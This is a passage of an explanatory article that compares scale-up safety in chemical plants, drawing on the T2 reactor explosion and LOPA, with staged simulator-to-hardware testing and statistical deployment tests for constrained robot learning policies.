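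The pilot result also limits the size of the next step. If the engineer wants $\psi$ to stay below 0.2, the next vessel can be at most 1.3 times as wide and tall as the pilot vessel, which is about 1,000 litres. To use a larger vessel, the engineer has to change the process, for example by feeding in one ingredient slowly. Engineers can scale up in larger steps with a well-understood liquid mixture than with one that contains solids or is hard to stir.

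Pilot runs can miss problems that occur rarely or develop slowly. If cooling fails once in 175 batches, 20 pilot batches have only an 11 percent chance of including a failure. Synthron's condenser collected scale and rust for about thirty years, far longer than any pilot run. The specialists who run a pilot plant may also know about hazards that production operators never hear of, as Morton's researchers did. A pilot plant kept at or below its normal temperature would have missed T2's second reaction, just as the 110 test batches did.

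### Giving a small test the large plant's weaknesses

Engineers can also work backwards from the production plant, a method called scale-down. They identify something the large plant does badly, such as cooling or mixing, and make the small test equally bad at it.

Knoechel and Wood's production vessel, for example, can remove about 31 watts of heat per litre when its coolant is 50 K colder than the mixture. A one-litre vessel of the same shape removes as much heat per litre when its coolant is 2.6 K colder. A chemist can therefore give the small vessel the large one's cooling capacity per litre by keeping the difference at 2.6 K.

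But the chemist cannot leave the coolant at a fixed temperature. If the mixture in the production vessel warms by 5 K, the difference between mixture and coolant grows from 50 K to 55 K, and the jacket removes 10 percent more heat. In the small vessel, the same warming would raise the difference from 2.6 K to 7.6 K and almost triple the heat removed. This extra cooling could stop a runaway that would continue in the plant. To imitate the plant, a computer has to warm the coolant as the mixture warms.

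A scale-down test that copies one weakness of a large plant can create another that the plant does not have. For example, a chemist can imitate slow mixing by turning down the laboratory stirrer. In a vessel 21 times as wide and tall as the laboratory one, with the same stirring power per litre, mixing takes 7.6 times as long, so the laboratory stirrer should turn 7.6 times more slowly. It would then have only 1/441 of its original power per litre, and in a process like T2's it might no longer break the molten sodium into droplets, as the plant's stirrer did.

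A robotics team can use the same approach. If the robot will carry a heavy load, run on an ageing battery and receive commands over a slow network, the team can add weights, lower the motor torque and delay the commands in laboratory trials. These trials reproduce the ordinary conditions of full use, whereas fault injection imitates broken parts. The team should also test the conditions together, since Liu and Thapa Magar found that a delay and a turned camera together caused far more violations than their separate effects would suggest.

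### Four stages for a policy

A policy can go through a similar series of steps. The table gives one reasonable set of measurements and stopping rules.

| Stage | What it adds | What to measure | What should stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | Nothing new | Expected cost, on average and in the worst part of the parameter range | A cost over the budget anywhere in the range, or no margin below it |
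| Second, independent simulator | Different physics code and a realistic low-level controller | The same costs in the same test cases, and how far the policy goes past each limit | A cost over the budget, or a broken limit in a case that was clean before |
| Restricted hardware trials | The real machine, at low speed and away from people | True cost from a separate instrument, the policy's commands, every human intervention | Any violation that neither simulator predicted |
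| Full use | Full speed, full load and varied surroundings | The same, per hour or per kilometre | A cost that climbs towards the budget as speed or load increases |

Hsu, Ren and colleagues built an early form of this sequence in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023). According to As and colleagues, it fine-tunes the policy in a high-fidelity simulator before deployment. Silveira, Marshall and Givigi (2025) set out a general procedure in *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications*. The engineer measures the robot, trains a policy in a simple simulator, improves it in a more detailed one and finally trains it on hardware. For Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, they sent a grid of speed commands, recorded the robot's actual speeds with motion capture, and built the difference between commanded and actual speeds into the simple simulator.

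In their procedure, a policy moves to the next stage when it reaches a set score or when the engineers judge it ready. They suggest success rate and total reward as the scores. A policy could therefore pass every stage without anyone checking its safety cost.

Both approaches also train the policy in the more detailed simulator. This may well improve the policy, but the simulator is then no longer an independent test, because training can exploit its errors too. The extra training also produces a new policy, so the results from the earlier stage do not apply to it. To get evidence about a constraint, a team should put one unchanged policy through every stage or reserve another simulator for testing only.

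In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in a simulator called CARLA to run in a full-size electric van. Just before the hardware trials, they fed one policy recorded images from the van's camera and checked the speeds it output. At a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby, the average was 32.4 km/h when their software detected no hazard and 30.0 km/h when it detected one. The policy did react, but the test cannot show whether it would have stopped in time, because the recording stays the same whatever the policy does.

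When the policy drove, the van's software capped the speed at 15 km/h, although the policy could request up to 35 km/h. Such a cap protects people but hides what the policy would do without it, so the team should record the speeds the policy requests as well as the speeds the van reaches.

A speed cap also changes the physics of the test. If the van brakes at 3 m/s², it needs about 3 metres to stop from the trial speed of 15 km/h and about 16 metres from the full speed of 35 km/h. The policy relies on a map that software reconstructs from one camera, and this map becomes unreliable beyond about 15 metres. The stopping distance is therefore about 0.2 of the usable view at the trial speed and slightly more than all of it at full speed. This ratio can set the size of the next step, much as the Semenov number does. Raising the cap to 20 km/h would increase the ratio to about 0.34.

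However, the ratio applies only to braking. A chemical mixture has the same possible reactions in the pilot plant as in production, but a policy at 35 km/h may reach states that never occurred at 15 km/h, and nobody can calculate what it will do in them.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

A team can also make the policy more cautious before it reaches hardware. In the method of As and colleagues, the robot trains in one randomized simulator while several others start from the same state and action and predict what will happen next. The method then adds a penalty to the cost wherever the predictions disagree:

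$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for one part of the next state, such as a joint angle, and $n$ is the number of simulators. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then continues as usual, with the same budget $d$.

Suppose four simulators predict knee angles of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 radians after an ordinary step, a variance of 0.0002. After a fast turn they predict 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70, a variance of 0.02. With $\lambda=50$, the ordinary step adds 0.01 to the cost and the fast turn adds 1. The fast turn therefore adds as much to the cost as a joint-limit violation, even if no joint came near its limit, and the policy learns to avoid fast turns.

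The penalty takes the place of the unknown term in the bound on real cost. As and colleagues prove that the policy meets its constraint on hardware if the penalty is at least as large as that term. They also show that, with high probability, the distance between the simulated and real next states is at most

$$k_1\,v(s,a)+k_2\,\varepsilon+r(n).$$

$k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how far the real dynamics can be from the average of the randomized simulators. The remainder $r(n)$ shrinks towards zero as the number of simulators grows, but adding simulators does not reduce $\varepsilon$. An effect all the simulators omit, such as tyre forces, adds to $\varepsilon$ but does not show up in the disagreement between them.

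The method may still help in such a case, because it makes the policy more careful in general. When As and colleagues ran the race-car test with missing tyre forces, only their method, of the four they compared, stayed within the budget. It also met the budget in the five other simulated tasks, while ordinary domain randomization failed in all six. In the three tasks where they varied the number of simulators, eight were enough.

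They then tested the method on two physical machines, a remote-controlled race car and the Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. Each collision was scored by the car's kinetic energy at impact, so a hard crash counted more than a light touch. The Go1 had the walking task and joint limit described earlier. The researchers ran five trials of each car policy and ten of each Go1 policy, giving every Go1 policy the same commands.

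On both machines, the penalized policies met the budget in simulation and on hardware, while the policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met it only in simulation. The extra caution did little to reduce task performance. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of reward when moved to hardware. The penalized race car did better at its task than the ordinary one, which drove so fast that it often overshot the goal.

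The researchers repeated the Go1 experiment using proximal policy optimization instead of soft actor-critic. The ordinary policies again met the constraint only in simulation, and the penalized ones met it on the robot too. So the result does not depend on one learning algorithm, although both experiments used the same robot and task.

On the race car, they also tried the simpler precaution of training the ordinary method with a smaller budget. Budgets of 7.5 and zero lowered the cost on hardware, but not enough to satisfy the constraint. With a budget of zero, the algorithm found no policy that met the constraint. A smaller budget also applies the same extra caution everywhere, while the penalty concentrates it where the simulators disagree.

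A rival method, RAMU, followed the commands in 12 percent of its Go1 trials and fell over in the rest. The penalized policies completed all their trials without falling. RAMU's falls are weak evidence against its approach to safety, because its policies trained in a single simulator without domain randomization. As and colleagues think this training setup is the main reason for the falls, and suggest that combining the two methods might work better.

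These hardware results are encouraging, but they come from small samples of similar trials. The race car started from roughly the same place in all five trials, with the goal and obstacles in fixed positions, so the trials were close to repeats of one test. More trials from the same starting point would leave most of the arena untested.

As and colleagues also used the hardware to choose $\lambda$. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it between tests on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the budget. This is a sensible way to run a pilot stage because the most cautious policy is tested first. But the final policy has almost no margin below the budget, and the trials that selected it are not independent evidence that it is safe. The team would need fresh trials with $\lambda$ fixed to get that evidence.

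### A second simulator and ten clean flights

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* reports on one drone policy at three stages, without retraining between them. The second simulator had more realistic dynamics than the first and a separate low-level flight controller. The safety constraint used a cost that rises as the drone approaches an obstacle and reaches about 1 at the obstacle's edge. The researchers trained the policy to keep a smoothed maximum of this cost over each flight below 0.35.

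| | Training simulator | Second simulator | Physical drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flights | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Error in following the intended speed | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Smoothed maximum cost | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mean deepest intrusion | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | None |

Moving to the second simulator raised the speed error by only 13 percent, but the drone also went much deeper into the obstacles' space, by up to 97.1 mm. A team that looked only at speed error might have missed this. A second simulator is meant to catch such problems, and here it let the researchers find one without risking a drone.

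None of the ten physical flights had an intrusion, which shows that the policy can control a real drone and that large intrusions do not happen on most flights. This is not enough to conclude that the second simulator overestimated the risk of intrusions, because the flights covered only a tenth of the test cases, and those cases may have been easier than the rest. A fair comparison would match each physical flight with the simulated flight for the same case.

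The smoothed maximum cost suggests that the second simulator was about right. It averaged 0.84 on the physical drone, compared with 0.86 in the second simulator and 0.67 in the training simulator. The drone therefore passed obstacles about as closely as the second simulator predicted, without quite entering their space. All three averages are far above the training limit of 0.35. That limit applied to training flights, which may have been easier than the test flights, but the absence of intrusions did not mean that the constraint held.

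In a further test that supports this reading, the drone flew a continuous course of 12 legs around four obstacles, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 metres. It reached all 12 goals, but on one leg it went up to 8 cm into an obstacle's space, close to the second simulator's worst case. The researchers measured clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so if an obstacle's boundary did not allow for the drone's width, a rotor could have entered the space even on a flight with no recorded intrusion.

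### Fewer collisions on shorter trips

A safety metric can also improve for reasons unrelated to safety. One of the driving policies that Huang and colleagues studied, ChatScene-SAC, originally trained with a perfect overhead map of the traffic and direct control of steering and throttle. To prepare it for the van, they first had it request a path and a speed, which a simple controller carried out. They then replaced the perfect map with the one reconstructed from camera images. The table gives the simulation results near the end of training at each step.

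| | Original | New controls | New controls and camera map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that ended in a collision | 85% | 65% | 33% |
| Mean distance per trip | 320 m | 151 m | 72 m |
| Collisions per kilometre | 11.3 | 16.3 | 25.7 |

The share of trips with a collision fell by more than half, but collisions per kilometre more than doubled. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement to shorter, more cautious trips. Their per-kilometre figures are higher than the other two rows would suggest, but dividing the average number of collisions by the average distance also gives an increase, from 2.7 to 4.6 per kilometre.

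Running a red light ends a test trip, so the trip cannot include a collision further along the road. In 30 later test trips with the camera map, this policy collided 12 times, ran a red light 12 times and completed the route 6 times. If running a red light did not end the trip, the collision count might rise even though the policy was the same.

Per-kilometre figures can also mislead, because a policy can lower them by driving long distances on empty roads. A team comparing two stages should use the same routes for both and report the distance covered and why each trip ended.

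The van trials show that results are hard to compare when the stages use different tests. The best policy for the van, DriveVLM-RL, completed 27 percent of its simulated test routes but 75 to 90 percent of its tasks on real roads. The road tests were easier because the van performed three separate tasks at low speed, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights. In simulated towns it had not trained in, the same policy completed at most 10 percent of routes.

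### Why task success and safety need separate figures

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UniBYD*, trained policies for robot hands with two, three and five fingers, starting from recordings of human hands. They report success rates above 95 percent in simulation and 62 percent on hardware (93 of 150 trials). The drop may be smaller than it looks, because average success in simulation across their full set of tasks was only 58 to 86 percent, depending on the hand.

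The success rate does not measure how often the robots did something unsafe, but Tian and colleagues also list the reasons for failure, which allow a rough estimate.

| Reason for failure | Share of the 150 trials |
|---|---|
| Hand knocked the object over or out of place | 19% |
| Hand dropped the object | 9% |
| Hand or arm reached the limit of its movement | 7% |
| Hand or object hit the table | 3% |

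If the safety constraint covers only the limits of movement, the robots broke it in at least 7 percent of trials. Counting contact with the table as well raises the figure to 10 percent, and adding collisions with the object raises it to 29 percent. A success rate of 62 percent is compatible with all three figures.

During training, Tian and colleagues penalized commands outside the permitted range, and they describe the resulting policy as "inherently safe on the real robot". Yet in 7 percent of trials, or about ten, the hand or arm still reached a limit and an emergency stop ended the attempt. A single success rate would have counted these trials with those in which the robot dropped the object.

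Task performance and safety can also change independently. The wheeled robot described earlier lost about 8 percentage points of task success on hardware while its safety rate stayed at about 99 percent. On the Go1, the ordinary policies kept about as much of their reward as the penalized ones but broke the constraint. Judging safety by task performance would therefore have overestimated the risk for the wheeled robot and underestimated it for the Go1.

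Combining task completion and limit violations into one score does not solve the problem, because with some weights two very different robots could receive the same score. A robot that stands still completes no tasks and breaks no limits, while a reckless one may finish most of its tasks but break a limit in many of them.

Huang and colleagues classified each of their van trials as a success, a safety violation if the human safety driver had to intervene, or a stall if the van stayed safe but did not finish. At a stop sign with pedestrians sometimes near the crossing, DriveVLM-RL had 15 successes, 4 interventions and 1 stall in 20 trials. A second policy, VLM-RL, had 2 successes, 16 interventions and 2 stalls. Its 10 percent success rate alone would not have shown that 16 of its 18 failures were safety violations. In simulation, the two policies had collided about equally often, 9 and 8 times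 in 30 trips, although VLM-RL collided at higher speed.

Even these counts can miss a broken constraint. If the van passed too close to a pedestrian and the driver did not react, the trial still counted as a success. To catch such cases, a team has to measure the distance to the pedestrian in every trial, including those counted as successes.

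## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

A team that records violations separately still has to decide how many clean trials are enough. T2's record shows that a long run of successes can prove little. The company made 133 batches at the larger size, from Batch 42 to Batch 174, before the one that exploded. The fire destroyed the records of the later batches, so nobody can check how each one went. But if the batches were independent and equally risky, even 133 without a runaway would be compatible with a runaway in 2.2 percent of batches, or about 3.5 a year at three batches a week.

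### What a run of successes proves

Let $p$ be the chance of a runaway in one batch. The chance of $n$ clean batches in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95 percent upper bound, $p_u$, is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p_u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n=133$ this gives 0.022. This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower. But a process that runs away on average once in 100 batches would still produce 133 batches without a runaway about a quarter of the time.

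Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no patient in a small trial came to harm. The formula can be approximated as $3/n$, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect these specialists to use the rule when a side effect did not occur in any trial.

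| Clean runs in a row | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 133 | 2.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Ten robot trials without a violation therefore do not rule out that the policy breaks its constraint in a quarter of all runs. A robotics team could probably run 299 trials. A plant that makes three batches a week would need 192 years to run the number of trials in the last row.

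These figures also hold only if the trials resemble actual use and the risk stays constant. The risk at T2 probably changed over time, since the company ran its cooling parts until they broke.

Adding the smaller batches before Batch 42 would not have strengthened T2's case. If Batches 11 to 41 also had no runaways, including them would lower the bound to 1.8 percent, but the formula is valid only if every batch has the same chance of a runaway. Each larger batch could release a third more heat, while the cooling surface in contact with the mixture grew by less than a third because the bottom of the vessel stayed the same size. The smaller batches may well have been safer, in which case including them would make the larger ones look safer than they were.

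Earlier evidence can still be used, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what people already believe about the risk and updates it with the new data. An engineer might decide to count a clean small batch as a quarter of a clean large one. The 31 small batches would then lower the bound from 2.2 to 2.1 percent. This weight is a judgement, but colleagues can see and challenge it.

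A clean record also bounds the average cost less tightly than it bounds the failure rate. Suppose 100 runs all have zero cost, but a single run could have a cost as high as 1,000. The failure rate could still be 3 percent, so the expected cost could be 30. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses 100 test runs to bound the chance that a learned policy exceeds its budget in a run, and notes that a useful bound on the mean cost would need more runs.

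### How chemical plants decide to start up

The formula fails if a team decides when to stop counting after seeing the results. Suppose the team wants ten clean trials in a row and restarts the count after each violation. A policy that breaks its limit in 20 percent of trials has an 11 percent chance of passing in the first ten trials, and it will pass after an average of about 42. The team can prevent this by writing down its acceptance criteria before the first trial, including the number of trials, the conditions and what counts as a failure.

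US process safety law also requires a company to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure before it analyses the hazards of a process (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The company must also evaluate the consequences of going outside those limits. Before it brings hazardous chemicals into a new or significantly changed plant, it must carry out a pre-startup safety review. The review must confirm four things, each of which has a natural equivalent for a learned policy.

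| What the rule requires for a new plant | Equivalent for a learned policy |
|---|---|
| Construction and equipment match the design | The robot, its sensors and its software match the versions in the tests |
| Safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate | Staff have written instructions for running, maintaining and stopping the robot |
| The company has analysed the hazards and resolved the recommendations | Every hazard on the HAZOP worksheet has a test result or a safeguard |
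| Everyone who operates the process has completed training | Operators have practised taking over from the policy |

OSHA (1992), the US workplace safety agency, introduced this rule, and the Environmental Protection Agency has a nearly identical one in the Code of Federal Regulations. Neither rule requires a minimum number of successful runs or names a person who can refuse to start the plant. Companies commonly add a signature from a named manager. A robotics team should do the same, ideally choosing someone who loses nothing from a delay. At T2, the engineer who declared the start-up a success was a co-owner writing to his investors.

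T2 did not have to hold such a review. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company used no chemicals on OSHA's list, and OSHA's tests found that the mixture in the first step was not flammable enough for the rule to apply. More than half of the 167 serious reactive accidents from 1980 to 2001 that the Board studied also involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's rule covered.

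### Testing a policy with another policy's data

Hardware trials require the team to run the policy whose safety is in doubt. A plant or robot that already has a working controller offers another source of evidence. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) showed in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* how to put a confidence bound on a policy's performance using only data from other policies.

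The same three researchers turned this into a deployment test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Their method uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. It tests only one because each extra candidate tested on the same data would have its own chance of passing by luck. On a standard toy problem, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the exact version of the test could approve a better policy after 900 runs. Approximate versions needed fewer runs, but their error rates can be higher than stated. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies an approximate version to driving, replacing the current policy only when a lower bound on the new policy's performance is above the current policy's estimated performance.

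Repeating the test raises the chance of wrongly passing a bad policy. If each test does so with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of at least one such mistake in $k$ tests can be as high as $k\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, this bound reaches 1 after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2015 paper, which gave the bound as $2\delta$.

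### How Dejavu works

Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Dejavu, for a long series of updates. Each update goes through five steps.

1. The team trains a candidate in simulation, starting from a policy it already trusts and penalizing large departures from it. Then it freezes the candidate.
2. It runs the trusted policy on the real system and records the states, actions and costs.
3. It reweights these costs to estimate what the candidate's expected cost would be.
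4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on that cost, and collects more runs of the trusted policy if the bound is too high.
5. It deploys the candidate once the bound is at or below the limit. If this takes too much data, it rejects the candidate, keeps the data and tries another.

The reweighting works because both policies sometimes choose the same actions. Suppose a robot crosses a room either fast or slowly. The trusted policy goes fast 20 percent of the time and the candidate would do so 40 percent of the time. Each fast run then gets a weight of $0.4/0.2=2$, and each slow run a weight of $0.6/0.8=0.75$. If 20 fast runs had an average cost of 3 and 80 slow runs an average cost of 0.5, the trusted policy's mean cost was 1.0 and the estimate for the candidate is

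$$\frac{2\times 20\times 3+0.75\times 80\times 0.5}{100}=1.5 .$$

In a run with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios so far:

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad C_{p^{*}}(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the trusted policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate and the average is over real runs of $\pi$.

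These formulas do not use a simulator. The probability of a run depends on the policy's choices and on how the real system responds to them. The probabilities of those responses are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass it, but it does not make a bad candidate more likely to pass than the stated error allows. The candidate must be independent of the test data, so the team may not use those data in training.

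The upper bound comes from an imaginary series of bets. Let $m$ be the cost limit and $Y$ the weighted cost of a run, both as fractions of the largest possible weighted cost. The capital starts at 1, and each run multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(m-Y),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. Cheap runs raise the capital and expensive runs lower it. If the candidate's true mean cost were at or above the limit, these bets would at best break even on average, and a theorem of Jean Ville's from 1939 says that the capital would then have a chance of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. At a test level of $\alpha=0.01$, the team can therefore deploy the candidate when the capital reaches 100. Since the theorem covers every moment at once, the team may check after each run and stop as soon as the candidate passes. This avoids the problem with counting clean trials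 until a long enough streak turns up.

### Sharing out the allowed error

Dejavu fixes the total chance of ever approving an unsafe policy and divides it among an unlimited number of updates. The shares are

$$\frac12,\ \frac16,\ \frac1{12},\ \frac1{20},\ \dots,\ \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)},\ \dots$$

which add up to exactly 1. With a total of 7.5 percent, the first share is 3.75 percent and the second is 1.25 percent. Each share belongs to the period in which one trusted policy is in use, and Dejavu reserves part of it in case the first candidate fails and others follow.

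These shares soon become tiny, and a smaller test level requires more data. When a candidate is approved, Dejavu therefore carries the test's level over to the next test. This is valid because approving a safe candidate is not an error, so that part of the allowance is unused. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later mistakes cannot make it fail again. If every candidate is approved, the test level settles at about 65 percent of the total, or 4.8 percent here, instead of falling to zero.

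### How much real data the test needs

Two quantities largely determine the amount of data. The slack $s$ is the distance between the candidate's expected weighted cost and the limit. The headroom $\Gamma$ is the distance between the limit and the largest possible weighted cost. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs before approval is at least

$$2\ln\!\Big(\frac1\alpha\Big)\frac{\Gamma}{s}.$$

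At a test level of 0.01 and a headroom of 100 times the slack, this is $2\times 4.605\times 100\approx 920$ runs. The betting rule gives nearly the same number. Even if every run has zero cost, the largest allowed bet multiplies the capital by only 1.005 per run, so reaching 100 takes 924 runs. Costs that vary a lot from run to run can increase this number.

A ratio of 100 is realistic. In one of the test tasks, the limit is 5 and the largest possible weighted cost is about 272, so a candidate with an expected cost of 2.5 has a ratio of 107. A robot that finishes a run every minute could collect 920 runs in about 15 hours, while T2 would have needed almost six years.

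### Simulated trials of Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. A running robot had to stay below 3.21 metres per second, a small vehicle had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones, and an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding icy tiles. The "production" system was also a simulation, but with different settings. In the vehicle task, for example, the vehicle's motors were stronger than in training and responded one step late.

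| Method | How it updates the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | Trains directly on the production system | Highest reward, but often over the cost limit |
| The 2015 deployment test | Proposes and tests candidates with production data | Safe, with almost no improvement |
| The method of As and colleagues | Trains in simulation with a penalty, deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
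| Dejavu | Trains in simulation, tests with production data | Safe, with the most reward of the three safe methods |

Dejavu used up to 10 million production steps per seed. As and colleagues' method nominally used none, but the researchers chose its penalty weight by trying several values on the production system. The 2015 test also had to find its candidates without a simulator, so the experiment cannot show how much of Dejavu's advantage over it comes from the new test.

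Dejavu's guarantee allowed a 10 percent chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, including 2.5 percent for the chance that the starting policy was unsafe. Twenty seeds are too few to confirm this, because even if none had an unsafe deployment, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 14 percent on that chance.

The guarantee also assumes that no cumulative weight reaches the cap of about 2.7, which Dejavu sets to stop a few runs from dominating the estimate. Some weights did reach it, which makes the estimated cost too low. On average, the capped weights kept 80 percent of their total in the running task, 92 percent in the vehicle task and 98 percent on the grid. If 20 percent were missing at every step of the running task, and all of it fell on violations, the candidate's true cost could be 20 higher than the estimate, when the limit was 5. Separate measurements of the deployed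 policies found no such problem, but a team should still check the percentage of weight kept before relying on the guarantee.

### Where the guarantee stops

Dejavu needs a safe policy to start from, which a new robot or a new chemical process may not have. That policy must also choose its actions partly at random and sometimes take the ones the candidate would choose. If it never goes fast, for example, there are no fast runs to reweight. Many industrial controllers always respond to a given reading in the same way, so they would provide no usable data about a different policy. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in earlier tests based on reweighting, which could not be used to approve candidates that differed too much from the current policy.

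Conditions must also stay the same. Tangri and Calliess assume independent runs on a system whose behaviour does not change, and they list this as a limitation. A reactor whose cooling jacket slowly fills with mineral scale violates that assumption, and engineers could use data from a clean jacket to approve a policy that is unsafe with a dirty one.

The most serious limitation for a chemical plant is that the guarantee covers average cost, which can stay within the budget despite a rare runaway. A team could instead count only runaways, giving each a cost of 1 and setting a limit of one in 10,000 runs. The slack could then be at most 0.0001, and with the same cap on the weights, the test would need at least 250,000 runs at a level of 0.01.

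Some researchers constrain the cost of each decision instead of the average cost. *Safety by Design* (2026) requires each decision's actual cost to stay below a threshold with high probability. It covers single decisions rather than long runs, and it assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is not true for a fully loaded reactor with no cooling.

Chemical engineers usually handle rare disasters by assuming that the failure happens. When Knoechel and Wood calculated how hot their mixture could get without cooling, they did not need to know how often cooling fails. US environmental rules similarly require plants that handle listed chemicals to describe their worst-case release and how far the chemicals could travel, as the Board notes. At T2, even 133 batches allowed only a vague estimate of how likely a disaster was, but laboratory tests before Batch 1 could have shown clearly that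 an uncooled batch could burst the reactor.

Worst-case calculations still miss undiscovered reactions, and they are harder to apply to a learned policy because nobody can work out its worst action. But a team can often limit the harm any action could do. If a speed cap that works independently of the policy limits a van to 15 km/h, the van will have less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have at 35 km/h.

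## Protection that does not depend on the learned constraint

A chemical plant has several protections like the van's speed cap, arranged so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. They give much less protection if a single fault can disable several at once.

### The layers around a reactor

Engineers start by making the process itself less dangerous, which they call inherently safer design. Knoechel and Wood's slow feed is an example.

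The basic control system then keeps the temperature steady by adjusting the coolant valve. If the temperature climbs anyway, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If that doesn't work, an automatic shutdown system, or trip, stops the feed and starts emergency cooling. The last layer is pressure relief. A valve opens, or a thin metal rupture disk bursts, and lets the contents out before the vessel itself bursts.

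A machine with a learned policy can have similar layers.

| Layer | Reactor | Robot or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer design | Slow feed, small batches | Light arms, low top speed |
| Basic control | Controller for the coolant valve | The learned policy |
| Alarm | High-temperature alarm and an operator | Warning to a human supervisor |
| Automatic shutdown | Trip that stops the feed | Safety filter or recovery policy |
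| Last resort | Relief valve or rupture disk | Padding, bumpers, mechanical stops |

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate the combined effect of the layers. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each layer fails when needed.

Suppose the cooling control on a batch reactor fails once in ten years. This rate is realistic because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Control systems*, does not let companies claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than about once in 11 years. HSE also gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm. The other figures in the table are invented but reasonable.

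| Layer | Probability of failure when needed | How often the trouble gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling control | – | Once in 10 years |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The result is only as good as the probabilities. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, say that the method gives the risk to within an order of magnitude if users follow its rules, and that many do not. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent the method, complain that companies copy probabilities from a list without checking them against their own equipment.

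Many relief valves, for example, have a second valve in the same pipe, which workers close for maintenance. Several companies found that workers had left this second valve closed 1 to 4 percent of the time, even when it was tagged to stay open. An industry guide therefore sets the failure probability of such a relief system at 0.1 until the site shows that its system is more reliable. At that probability, the reactor in the table would burst once in 100,000 years.

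### One thermometer for three layers

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the control system, the alarm and the trip all use the same thermometer, and that a thermometer stuck at a low reading causes a fifth of the control failures, or 0.02 per year. When this happens, the controller cuts the cooling because the mixture seems cool enough. The alarm stays silent and the trip does nothing, for the same reason. Only the relief valve is left:

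$$0.02\times 1\times 1\times 0.01=0.0002\ \text{per year},$$

which is once in 5,000 years. The other control failures add almost nothing to this. Sharing one thermometer has made the accident 200 times as frequent, although every component is as reliable as before. A company with 100 such reactors would expect one to burst every 50 years instead of every 10,000.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. More alarms on the same thermometer would not help, and a second thermometer of the same type might not help much either, because one technician could miscalibrate both. HSE suggests separate wiring and different technology for each protective system. The trip on this reactor could respond to pressure, for example.

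People can be a common cause too. HSL (2016), the regulator's laboratory, points out that operators often both run the process and respond when it goes wrong, and asks what happens if they rely on the control system's sensor. The operator in this example would see a normal temperature on the screen. Bridges and colleagues allow an analysis to count each work team only once per scenario. They say that if the layers are not independent, engineers cannot use LOPA and need a method that tracks the shared parts, such as a fault tree.

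### T2's rupture disk

A layer can also work as intended and still give no protection. T2's reactor had a 4-inch (10 cm) rupture disk. Employees told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the engineer had sized it for the most hydrogen he expected in normal operation, and that it was set to burst at 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, about 28 bar). The Board found no evidence that T2 had considered a runaway reaction as a source of pressure.

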